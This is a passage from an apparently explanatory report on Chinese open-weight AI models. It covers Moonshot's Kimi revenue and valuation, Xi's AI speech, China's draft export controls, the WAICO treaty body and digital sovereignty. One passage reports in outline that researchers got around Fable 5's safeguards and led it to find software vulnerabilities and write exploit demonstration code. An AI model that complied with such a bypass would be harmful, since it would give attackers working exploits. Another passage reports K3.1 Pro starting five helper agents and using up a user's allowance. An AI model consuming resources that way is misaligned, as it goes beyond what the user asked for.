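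K3.1 Pro customers may not save a third, though. The model produced about 150 million output tokens in the Artificial Analysis tests, against a median of 87 million for all models tested, and one long-term subscriber told TMTPost that the extra tokens roughly cancelled out the lower price. When another user, on a 199-yuan plan, asked K3.1 Pro to review the structure of a software project, it started five helper agents and used up the user's five-hour allowance in little more than ten minutes. Two days after the launch, Moonshot apologised for unnecessary use of allowances and gave subscribers back 25% of their monthly allowance. Such anecdotes come from the unhappiest users, but the token counts suggest that the complaint has some basis.

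### Whether openness can pay for larger models

Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which is roughly a recent month's subscription and usage income multiplied by twelve, passed $100 million in early March. It reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). This growth came before K3 and the revenue-sharing deals.

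Publishing its models' weights has probably helped Moonshot earn money. Its first model was closed and, according to Interconnected, attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. Programmers in the United States then began to notice Kimi, and an unknown start-up would have found it hard to buy that kind of attention. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the technology chief of DoorDash, the American delivery company, as saying that it gives "lower-level work" to K2.6.

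Open weights also let other companies take much of the benefit. Thinking Machines Lab used K2.5 to produce some of the early training data for Inkling, which now competes with Kimi. K2.5's licence did not entitle Moonshot to payment for this, and K3's probably would not either, because its revenue clause applies to companies that sell model access and have already passed $20 million. Hosts can be stricter than Moonshot, as Databricks is in forbidding customers to use Kimi models or their outputs to build a competing model.

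Moonshot's revenue is still small compared with what it has raised. In May alone, investors put in about $2 billion, more than six years of revenue at June's rate. The revenue figures leave out costs, so they do not show whether Moonshot makes a profit on running its models, let alone after paying to train them. At a 30% revenue share, hosts would need to sell $1 billion of Kimi services a year for Moonshot to earn another $300 million.

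For now, investors are paying for the larger training runs. Moonshot told its staff last December that it had more than 10 billion yuan in cash, would spend it on chips and on developing K3, and was in no hurry to go public, according to DoNews' *Kimi*, a page of dated news summaries. By May it had raised a total of 37.6 billion yuan (more than $5 billion), and by July it was telling investors that it might list in Hong Kong within six months.

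Moonshot's valuation rose even faster than its revenue. Investors valued the company at $4.3 billion in December 2025, more than $20 billion in May and $30 billion in July. The July figure comes from a source who spoke to Jiang for *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (2026). By September, China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) put the valuation at $50 billion in a round that was still under way. Even $30 billion was a hundred times June's annual recurring revenue, so investors must have expected either enormous growth or a chance to sell to someone who expected it.

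Moonshot filed confidentially for the Hong Kong listing at the start of September and hoped to raise about $3 billion. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* also reported that the company first had to dismantle its offshore holding company and move its legal home to China to satisfy Chinese regulators. Its investors by then included China Mobile, a state-owned phone company. The move and China Mobile's investment give Beijing more influence over Moonshot, but they don't show that the government chose its open-weight strategy.

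DeepSeek offers better evidence that an open-model company can earn substantial revenue. Its revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year by the autumn, TMTPost reports, up from less than $500 million a few months earlier. Nearly all of it came from API fees, and its chief executive told investors that a price rise had not driven customers away. Z.ai earned 86.5% of its revenue from its API and model platform in the first half of 2026, having previously depended mainly on installing models on customers' own machines. Both companies sell access to models whose weights they publish, apparently because most customers would rather pay per token than run a large model themselves. It is less clear whether these sales can also pay for the next generation of models.

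Alibaba has tried both approaches. It kept its Qwen3.6-Max-Preview model closed, which fits what Interconnected describes as an experiment in offering the most advanced Qwen only through Alibaba's cloud. Unlike Moonshot, Alibaba owns a cloud business, the leading one in China. Keeping the model closed makes sense for it because customers who come for the model may also buy storage and other services.

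Alibaba promised to open Qwen3.8 so soon after K3's launch that it was probably responding to Moonshot, though it may have planned the release earlier. By late August, it was also seeking a share of revenue from major users of its new open model, according to Reuters. Alibaba profits from K3 too, because it owns part of Moonshot, supplies it with chips and hosts its model, and it can afford experiments with openness that Moonshot cannot.

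Moonshot also depends heavily on foreign customers. By February, its revenue from abroad had overtaken that from China, according to DoNews. If Beijing restricted foreign access to the best Chinese models, Moonshot could lose much of its income just as it was asking the public to buy its shares.

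## What the Chinese government wants from open models, and the limits it is considering

The Chinese government wants Chinese AI to spread abroad and through its own economy, but it also wants to keep control of the technology. Releasing open weights helps the technology spread but makes it harder to control. In October 2026, after months of closed-door talks, the Commerce Ministry published draft rules meant to serve both aims. They would put the largest Chinese models under export control but make it easy for developers to publish them.

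### Xi's speech

Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, made four "observations" on AI at the Shanghai conference. His call for open source comes in the first, which is mostly about economic growth. He used the term only once, in a sentence about what "we", meaning all countries, should encourage. He named no company or model and did not promise that Chinese developers would keep publishing their weights.

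Xi makes firm commitments later, when he switches from "we should" to "I hereby announce". He promises training places, cooperation centres and a weather-warning system for developing countries, all of which China could deliver with closed models.

Xi also said that China was committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI". Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Downloadable weights come fairly close to that definition, but Xi's examples were a United Nations resolution, an action plan, a cooperation initiative and WAICO, not models.

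Xi also wanted to prevent "new historical injustice in AI", which he mentioned alongside the gap between countries with and without AI. The speech opened with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, so he probably meant that poor countries should not miss another technological revolution. But he did not say what would count as an injustice or who would have to correct it.

Xi also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. He named no country, but the obvious target is the American export controls. In the same passage, he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent malicious use, but did not say how to tell a reasonable security measure from an overstretched one. Three months later, China cited national security as a reason for its own export controls.

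The most novel part of Xi's speech concerned human control of AI. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of comments by specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Germany reported finding no earlier case of Xi referring to a "loss of control" specific to AI. Xi also distinguished "inherent" risks from "secondary" ones, which could indicate concern about flaws in the models as well as their misuse. Arcesati still found it unclear whether Chinese leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry that a capable system might pursue goals its makers never intended. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, noted that Xi gave these risks a prominent place, whereas Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end of such speeches or mention it only in passing.

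Open weights make human control difficult because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Xi asked for both and did not discuss the conflict.

### How much of this Beijing planned

There is some evidence for a state plan. The Five-Year Plan for 2021 to 2025 encouraged companies to open up their software code and hardware designs. In August 2025, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI Plus policy, which aims to expand the use of AI throughout the economy. The policy supports open-source AI communities and encourages universities to give students credit for contributing to open projects. In the July speech, Xi mentioned both AI Plus and the new Five-Year Plan, which began this year.

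K3's timing also looks suspicious. DigiChina's editors called the release "seemingly coordinated" with the conference.

But Moonshot could have chosen the launch date without government instructions, since the world's technology reporters were in town. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, visited Moonshot's stand and found it "relatively barebones", with free tokens for visitors who followed the company on social media. Moonshot also ran short of chips within days and did not publish the weights until a week after the conference closed. If officials had wanted K3 to demonstrate Chinese openness, publishing the weights in time for Xi's speech would have served that aim better.

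The order of events also supports this. DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released K2 before the State Council issued AI Plus. Neither AI Plus nor the earlier Five-Year Plan requires companies to publish their best models. ByteDance, Alibaba and the search company Baidu have all kept some of their models closed, and there is no public sign that Beijing punished them for it.

Lim and Wen therefore seem right to be cautious about seeing a geopolitical plan behind China's open models. Chinese companies chose to release them for their own reasons, and the state, which already favored open source in general, came to treat that choice as a national achievement.

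Chinese state media quickly presented K3 in political terms. On July 20, before the weights were published, China Daily's *Kimi K3 moment should prompt some to rethink AI's future* (2026) presented K3 as part of a clash between an American philosophy that concentrates power and a "more inclusive" Chinese one. The editorial did not mention China's own closed models. Nine days later, Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) connected K3 to Beijing's plans for global governance. Xinhua also reported that Moonshot had raised its computing efficiency "by 250 percent", but Moonshot had claimed 2.5 times the efficiency, an increase of 150%.

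Even if the government did not design the strategy, it has good reasons to continue it. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, wrote in the DigiChina collection that the popularity of Chinese open models is a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, especially while the United States has few cheap open alternatives. Xi's public praise also makes the strategy harder to abandon, because a ban on publishing weights would now contradict him as well as annoy China's AI companies.

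### The two-loop argument

In March 2026, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, argued that open models give China a larger industrial advantage through two loops. In the "digital loop", cheap open models attract developers around the world, whose adaptations and improvements help Chinese companies build better models, which attract more developers. In the "physical loop", Chinese factories, robots and logistics companies adopt the models and produce industrial data, which makes the next models more useful in industry. Because China has so much manufacturing, American companies would struggle to collect comparable data.

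The first half of the digital loop works. Xinhua, citing figures from Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models, reported that by March users had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined.

It is less certain that improvements others make to K3 will get back to Moonshot, because the licence does not require anyone to share an improved version with the company or report how they use the model. Cursor and Thinking Machines Lab have already used Kimi models to help build their own products. American companies can also learn from anything that Chinese companies publish.

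The best evidence that open release brings ideas back to Chinese laboratories comes from inside China. Moonshot's K2 used an architecture very similar to the one DeepSeek had published for V3, which saved Moonshot a lot of experimentation. K3's new attention method builds on Gated DeltaNet, a technique from a paper by researchers at MIT and Nvidia, which Moonshot could have read whether or not it published its own weights. Chinese laboratories gain from open exchange, but much of the gain comes from published research and from one another rather than from the millions of foreign downloads.

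The physical loop has a more basic problem, because a factory might choose an open model precisely to keep its data in the building. The developer then learns nothing from the factory's work unless the factory agrees to share that data. A closed model behind an API would send more data back. Open weights can speed up adoption by making AI cheaper and easier to customise, but someone still has to collect and clean the data and persuade competing manufacturers to share it. Vibration data from a milling machine is also of little use to a language model unless engineers build a system that can use it.

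The Commission's account of what Beijing hopes for is better supported. Xi told the conference that AI was moving "from the digital world into the physical world", and Arcesati finds that Chinese policymakers have high hopes that robots and other physical AI will raise growth. Open weights may help with that, but they probably matter less than China's factories and robot industry, which would produce industrial data even if every Chinese model were closed.

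If the physical loop starts to work, the models it produces may be less open than today's. The October draft would restrict exports of models trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" and ban exports of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive class. Some industrial data could well qualify as either.

### The talks in July

In June, the Commerce Ministry began discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). The national planning agency also took part, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models within China.

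These options are not a government plan. Gradient Flow pointed out that, apart from the reported meetings, there was only one unofficial proposal, from a round table of legal scholars. Reuters' account of the ministry's own ideas was less specific. According to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute, Reuters described simple licensing for weaker models and much closer control and monitoring for advanced ones.

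TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarises further details that the Financial Times reported two weeks later. Officials were considering whether to stop foreigners from downloading the weights of the most advanced models while letting them use the models online. For K3, this would have meant keeping the API and cancelling the open release. Companies warned the ministry that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad.

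In the talks, officials also discussed stricter criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models, according to FDD. American companies were then accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reported that leaking advanced technology could become a national security offence and that the government might limit who can fund AI start-ups. American investors would be an obvious target for such limits. Chinese authorities had also reportedly discouraged leading AI researchers from travelling to the United States.

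The government had already imposed some controls on companies. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the government prohibited the sale. Manus confirmed in August that the deal was off. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), the article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang from which this history is taken, argues that the case did much to bring about the new export rules. Separate regulations on investment abroad took effect on July 1.

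### The October draft

On October 16, the government formally proposed some of the limits under discussion. The proposal would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power, to China's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Commerce Ministry invited comments until November 15 (商务部, 2026).

The Commerce Ministry has revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok. The previous revision, in July 2025, added battery technologies, according to a note to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025).

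A large model would need a licence under the draft if it met any one of three technical conditions that 荣 lists:

- Its training took at least 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

K3 easily meets the second condition with 2.8 trillion parameters, although it uses only 104 billion of them for each token. It probably does not meet the first. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per token for every parameter in use, so K3 would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations only after about 160 trillion tokens, roughly ten times as many as Moonshot used for K2. Whether K3 meets the third condition depends on which ranking officials choose, and a new set of questions can change the order a lot, as K3.1 Pro's scores showed this autumn.

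The draft makes large exceptions for open technology. Technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers falls outside the controls, so K3 is exempt. For future open releases, the ministry promises automatic licences that exporters would get almost as soon as they apply, according to Xinhua's account of the ministry's explanations, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). The business news site Caixin (财新网, 2026) summarises the treatment of models over 2 trillion parameters in the same way in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*.

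In practice, a bank in Singapore could use Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion parameters, through Baidu's API without an export licence. Baidu would need a licence to give the bank a private copy to run on its own servers. It would also need one to publish the weights for everyone, including the bank, but would get it almost automatically.

Several of the ideas reported in July came out much milder in the draft:

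| Subject | Ideas reported in July | Draft of October 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Stop foreign downloads of the most advanced models | Automatic licences for new releases; existing releases exempt |
| Use through APIs and apps | Keep it available | Outside the controls |
| Private copies of restricted models abroad | Limit access to unreleased models | Licence needed; automatic if the developer runs the model on its own cloud abroad |
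| Chinese chip designs | Possibly bar foreign companies from making the chips | Automatic licences for having chips made abroad |
| Training data | Limit transfers abroad | Controls on models trained on important or core data |

The companies' warnings may have had an effect. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson said that officials had consulted major companies and taken industry's needs into account. Alternatively, officials may never have seriously intended the harsher options and may have raised them to see how companies would respond.

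Before October 16, a developer could upload its weights whenever it liked. Under the draft, the developer of a restricted model would first need a licence, even if approval were automatic. The government could later tighten approval without creating a new system. The spokesperson also promised extra help with technology exports among WAICO members, so the licences could serve foreign policy too.

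### What is in force in December 2026

The draft is not yet law. The consultation has closed, but there was no sign of a final catalogue by early December. For now, an exporter of a listed technology has to register with the Commerce Ministry before selling it abroad, licensing it for foreign use or passing control of it to a foreign owner. Exporters have to give details of the technology, its price and its recipient on the registration form, a requirement that fits poorly with a model anyone can download.

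DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went through this process within a week. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the result as state approval, citing a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The Chinese wording is weaker. According to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), the same account said that the two companies had completed their registration, and then their open-source releases and overseas licensing. Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) reported that the account also assured AI companies that they could continue their commercial plans "as usual". The government probably does not want to frighten companies out of publishing, since it advertised how smoothly the first cases went.

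A better test came on November 4, 19 days after the draft, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. The model is as large as K3, well above the proposed threshold. Moonshot presumably had to register it, and if so, the interim rules did not cause much delay.

There is no sign that DeepSeek, MiniMax or Moonshot faced the closer controls on advanced models that officials discussed in July. That could change if a Chinese company builds a model with much stronger hacking abilities. The draft would prohibit exports of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. A good general-purpose model can do some of both, so how the ministry would classify such a model matters more for the future of open weights than the 2-trillion-parameter threshold.

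### Safety or leakage

In July, Arcesati was unsure whether the planned restrictions came from real concern about unsafe AI or from fear that technology and know-how would leak abroad. The draft contains evidence of both motives.

The ministry put safety first in its explanation, warning that non-state groups or malicious organizations could use AI to attack critical infrastructure. There are reasons to take this warning seriously. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Beijing, according to AsiaOne's Reuters-based report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). In September, China and the United States set up a channel for telling each other about incidents with advanced AI.

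But much of the draft has little to do with dangerous AI. Parameter counts and world rankings measure a model's value at least as well as its danger, and the same announcement covers solar cell manufacturing. Chinese analysts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026) gave "preventing the outflow of core technologies" as a purpose alongside national security.

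The draft's easy licences for open releases don't fit well with either motive, safety or preventing leakage, because anyone can download a published model, including an American competitor or someone planning a cyberattack. The rules are much stricter about private transfers, sales of intellectual property and changes of ownership, through which China might lose a company like Manus. On present evidence, concern about leakage explains more of the draft than safety does, though Beijing seems to worry more about losing the people and companies that can make the next model than about losing a particular set of weights.

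Schaefer gives two reasons why Chinese models may not stay open, even though Xi supports openness. The first is that larger models cost more to train, which tempts companies to keep them closed and charge for all use. The second is that more powerful models are more dangerous to release. Schaefer expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

The draft only begins to address the second reason and does nothing about the first. It makes publishing weights easy but does not reward companies that publish them or penalise those that don't. A Chinese developer that does not publish its next model's weights can still sell access to foreign customers through an API without an export licence.

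## WAICO, the AI organization China founded in Shanghai

WAICO is China's attempt to build and host an international institution for AI. When China's Commerce Ministry promised in October 2026 to ease technology exports among WAICO members, none of them had yet ratified its founding agreement. So far the organization consists mostly of signatures, but the signatories span four continents and include several countries that are not close allies of Beijing.

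### From an initiative to a treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi proposed in 2023. It builds on two of them, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese policy on technical standards. These two principles are that countries should respect one another's sovereignty when they deploy AI and that they should develop it as a global public good under the United Nations.

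Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization at WAIC on July 26, 2025. Ma Zhaoxu of the Foreign Ministry said at the time that it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. For almost a year, no country formally announced that it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). In June 2026, Chinese officials said at a press conference that they were speeding up preparations, CGTN (2026) reported. Twenty-nine countries signed the treaty establishing the organization a month later, the day before Xi's speech.

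Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) describes WAICO as the first body of its kind, which is true only in the narrow sense that it has its own treaty and will have its own headquarters. Governments have worked together since 2020 in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which Canada and France proposed, but GPAI depends on the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, to host it.

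When China proposed WAICO in 2025, Ma put guidelines first among its priorities. By the time of the 2026 treaty, the first priority was "capacity building", which includes training and joint research. China may have made the change because governments are probably happier to accept training for their engineers than rules written in Shanghai.

### What the agreement sets up

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO is not a UN agency, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Its official aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

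WAICO's Council makes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit outside states and intergovernmental organizations as observers, so a European government could follow the work without joining.

SESEC lists three priorities for that work:

- Capacity building, through policy exchanges, technological cooperation, training and joint research.
- Matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, including by encouraging members to build open-source ecosystems together.
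- Supporting the UN's own work, such as the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

Standards are still part of the plan. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and making different countries' systems work together among WAICO's main functions.

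Neither the Foreign Ministry's summary nor SESEC's longer account covers funding, voting, or how many ratifications will bring the agreement into force, though the public copy of the agreement that SESEC cites may. The funding and voting rules will strongly affect how much control China has. If each country had one vote, the African members could easily outvote China. But if China paid most of the budget, it would have strong influence over the Secretariat under almost any voting rule.

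### Who has joined

Dominica signed on July 30 and seven more countries signed the next day, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). That brought the total to 37. The table groups them by region as SESEC does, with Russia under Asia.

| Region | Signed July 16 | Signed July 30–31 |
|---|---|---|
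| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
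| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November, China counted 38 founding members. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) gives the new total but does not name the latest country.

A Chinese government-linked centre estimated that the first 37 members had nearly half of the world's land and people, but both shares are around 40% based on standard population and area figures. China alone has more than two-fifths of the members' combined population.

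The 37 signatories do not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India or any member of the European Union. Several countries that China might have expected to attract are also missing, among them Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Nigeria. Thailand's leader came to Shanghai for the conference, but Thailand did not sign in July.

Many of the countries that did sign had joined Chinese projects before. Every member of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that China helped found, has signed except India. Pakistan, Indonesia, Belarus and Cuba were also founding members of an international mediation body that China set up in Hong Kong in May 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Forms New Global Mediation Group with Dozens of Countries* (2025).

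But WAICO includes more than China's friends. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to GPAI, so they evidently did not think they had to choose between the two. Vietnam signed despite its long-running territorial dispute with China in the South China Sea, though it sent only the acting head of its embassy.

### Slow progress since July

China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 in a decision published by Xinhua. China was the first member to ratify it. China says preparations for full operation are continuing, according to EconoTimes, and it is still inviting other countries to join.

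After the July signings, SESEC reported that WAICO had not yet settled its leadership. By early December there was still no public sign of a head or of any work under the organization's own name. This pace is normal for a treaty body, because national legislatures take time, but it means nobody can yet judge WAICO by its results.

### What Xi promised

Xi made more immediate offers in his July 17 speech. China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years and give 30 countries access to MAZU, a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. It would also set up cooperation centres with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports the plan for these centres in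 slightly more general terms.

The training offer is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries. A "training opportunity" could be anything from a degree to a week of seminars. Still, eight well-trained officials could make a difference in a small ministry with no AI specialists. MAZU's value is easier to judge, because a country that gets regular cyclones can use better warnings whatever it thinks of Chinese diplomacy.

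Xi made these offers to developing countries and regional groupings, and countries do not seem to need to join WAICO to benefit. India belongs to two of the six groupings and Egypt to three, but neither was among the 37. The pledges therefore help China's reputation more directly than they help WAICO recruit members.

The October promise of help with technology exports is a clearer benefit of joining. But the Commerce Ministry did not say what the help would be, and the draft export rules already make open releases easy for everyone.

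### The link to Chinese open models

The official summaries of WAICO don't require members to use Chinese models, and they don't mention Kimi K3 or any other Chinese model. The organization's open-source priority is about building ecosystems jointly. According to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry explained the country's membership as a commitment to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, and didn't mention access to any particular technology.

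The link between WAICO and China's open-weight strategy is an inference, though a reasonable one. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection, sees WAICO as "a pathway for pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", the chips, models and software that an AI service runs on. A week before the signing, Chinese diplomats at a UN meeting on AI described their country's cheap open models as a public good, according to TNW, citing Reuters. China's national planning agency also wrote of "contributing global public scientific goods to the Global South" in an action plan issued around the time of the conference.

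A ministry in Zambia can download K3 whether or not Zambia belongs to WAICO, so the organization is not needed to distribute weights. It could matter more afterwards, when someone has to teach the ministry's engineers to run a model. They will probably keep using whichever model they learned on. The matching service could introduce the ministry to Chinese cloud companies, since China is the only member with several developers near the frontier. Common technical standards could make Chinese systems the easiest to buy.

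None of this has happened yet under WAICO. SESEC compares the organization to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad, and says it is unclear whether members will get a real say or just adopt Chinese-led standards. The first courses and standards should give some indication. For example, it would be hard to call a course a sales channel if it taught engineers to compare Chinese, American and French open models.

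### Pax Silica and GPAI

George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng and Chan that WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, a framework the United States launched in late 2025 to work with allies and partners on the supply chains behind AI, such as the trade in chips. Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India have signed Pax Silica, and none of them was among WAICO's 37.

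WAICO can't have started as an answer to Pax Silica, because Li proposed it several months before Pax Silica existed. Pax Silica is mainly useful to countries that make part of the AI supply chain or want a secure place in it. WAICO offers training and a vote in a Council, which Lesotho can use even though it has little to contribute on chip supply. Chen's comparison works better as a description of how the two governments look for partners. Washington organises countries around the hardware, where it and its allies are strong, while Beijing offers help with using AI.

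GPAI is closer to WAICO in purpose, and both SESEC and Schaefer compare the two. GPAI's membership also shows why China's offer appeals to African countries, since Senegal is its only African member, while WAICO already has thirteen.

### A seat at whose table?

Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table. Xinhua also reported that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The remark was friendly but did not commit the UN to working through WAICO.

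Most countries do lack a frontier laboratory, and a handful of American and Chinese companies decide what the best models can do and who may use them. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as the voice of developing countries "left behind in the AI race", and that it had been making inroads in Southeast Asia by helping countries build their skills. Schaefer is sceptical of WAICO but thinks the offer is more attractive than most such Chinese efforts, because developing countries cannot afford the best American models and do not want to follow rules from institutions they did not build.

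WAICO can only partly solve this problem. The United States is not a member, so WAICO has no say over the American companies that make most of the leading models. Its members could agree on a common position and take it to the UN, which might matter more than any rule they made for themselves. But they could also end up exchanging one set of rule-makers for another, since most have limited technical capabilities and would rely on China for expertise.

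Schaefer doubts that WAICO will amount to much. China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been particularly successful, and she wanted to see a broader range of countries sign before believing that WAICO was gaining traction. She wrote this in July, before eight countries joined at the end of the month, but they broaden the membership only slightly. Vietnam and Georgia add some variety, while Iran and Sudan do not make WAICO look less like a group of states outside the Western camp. If a large democracy such as India or a single EU member joined, that would be much stronger evidence of traction.

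Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, accepts that China's offers matter to countries without frontier AI labs, but doubts that Beijing would keep its promises of equality and diversity when they conflicted with its politics. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not undermine "the cultural uniqueness of other nations". Taiwan is developing a language model based on its own government data, its minority languages and the traditional Chinese characters it uses, partly to avoid depending on Chinese models. Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

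Taiwan is an extreme case, because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and would not let it join WAICO as a state. Most members will never have a dispute like that with China, but Vietnam might. If Vietnam asked WAICO for help with a Vietnamese model that described the disputed islands in the South China Sea as Vietnamese, China would have to decide whether its respect for other countries' sovereignty included helping with that model.

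## Digital sovereignty and the appeal to developing countries

Digital sovereignty is a country's ability to run and govern its digital systems without depending on a foreign company or government. The argument that open weights provide it has three steps:

1. The company that hosts a model can withdraw it, raise its price, or monitor what customers do with it.
2. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall that copy.
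3. A government that holds the weights therefore controls its own supply of AI.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third holds only if the government has computers that can run the model and engineers to maintain them, and if the model stays good enough as others improve. Many of the countries most attracted to the argument have few such computers or engineers.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

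The first step was mostly hypothetical for frontier models until June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and did not explain the security concern in any detail. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026) noted that the government did not publish the order, so foreign customers could not read it.

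The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the problem, but if its tests were right, Washington cut the world off from Fable over a capability that an older Chinese model also had.

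The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. American organizations regained access to Mythos first, with government approval on June 26, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners.

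A host also has other kinds of control, as Fable's terms of use showed. A new filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Many subscribers could use Fable within their ordinary allowance only until July 7, after which they needed usage credits. Since the launch, Anthropic had also required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. There are good reasons for this rule, but a foreign ministry might still not want an American company to hold a month of its requests.

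The interruption lasted 19 days, and customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8, so the direct damage was probably modest for most of them. The precedent mattered more. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). He expected companies and governments to consider non-US models until Washington explained its criteria.

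### How other countries reacted

Several governments first asked for access to the American models to be restored. Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption, according to the German broadcaster DW. At the G7 summit in France that week, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. The European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners, Euronews (2026) reported.

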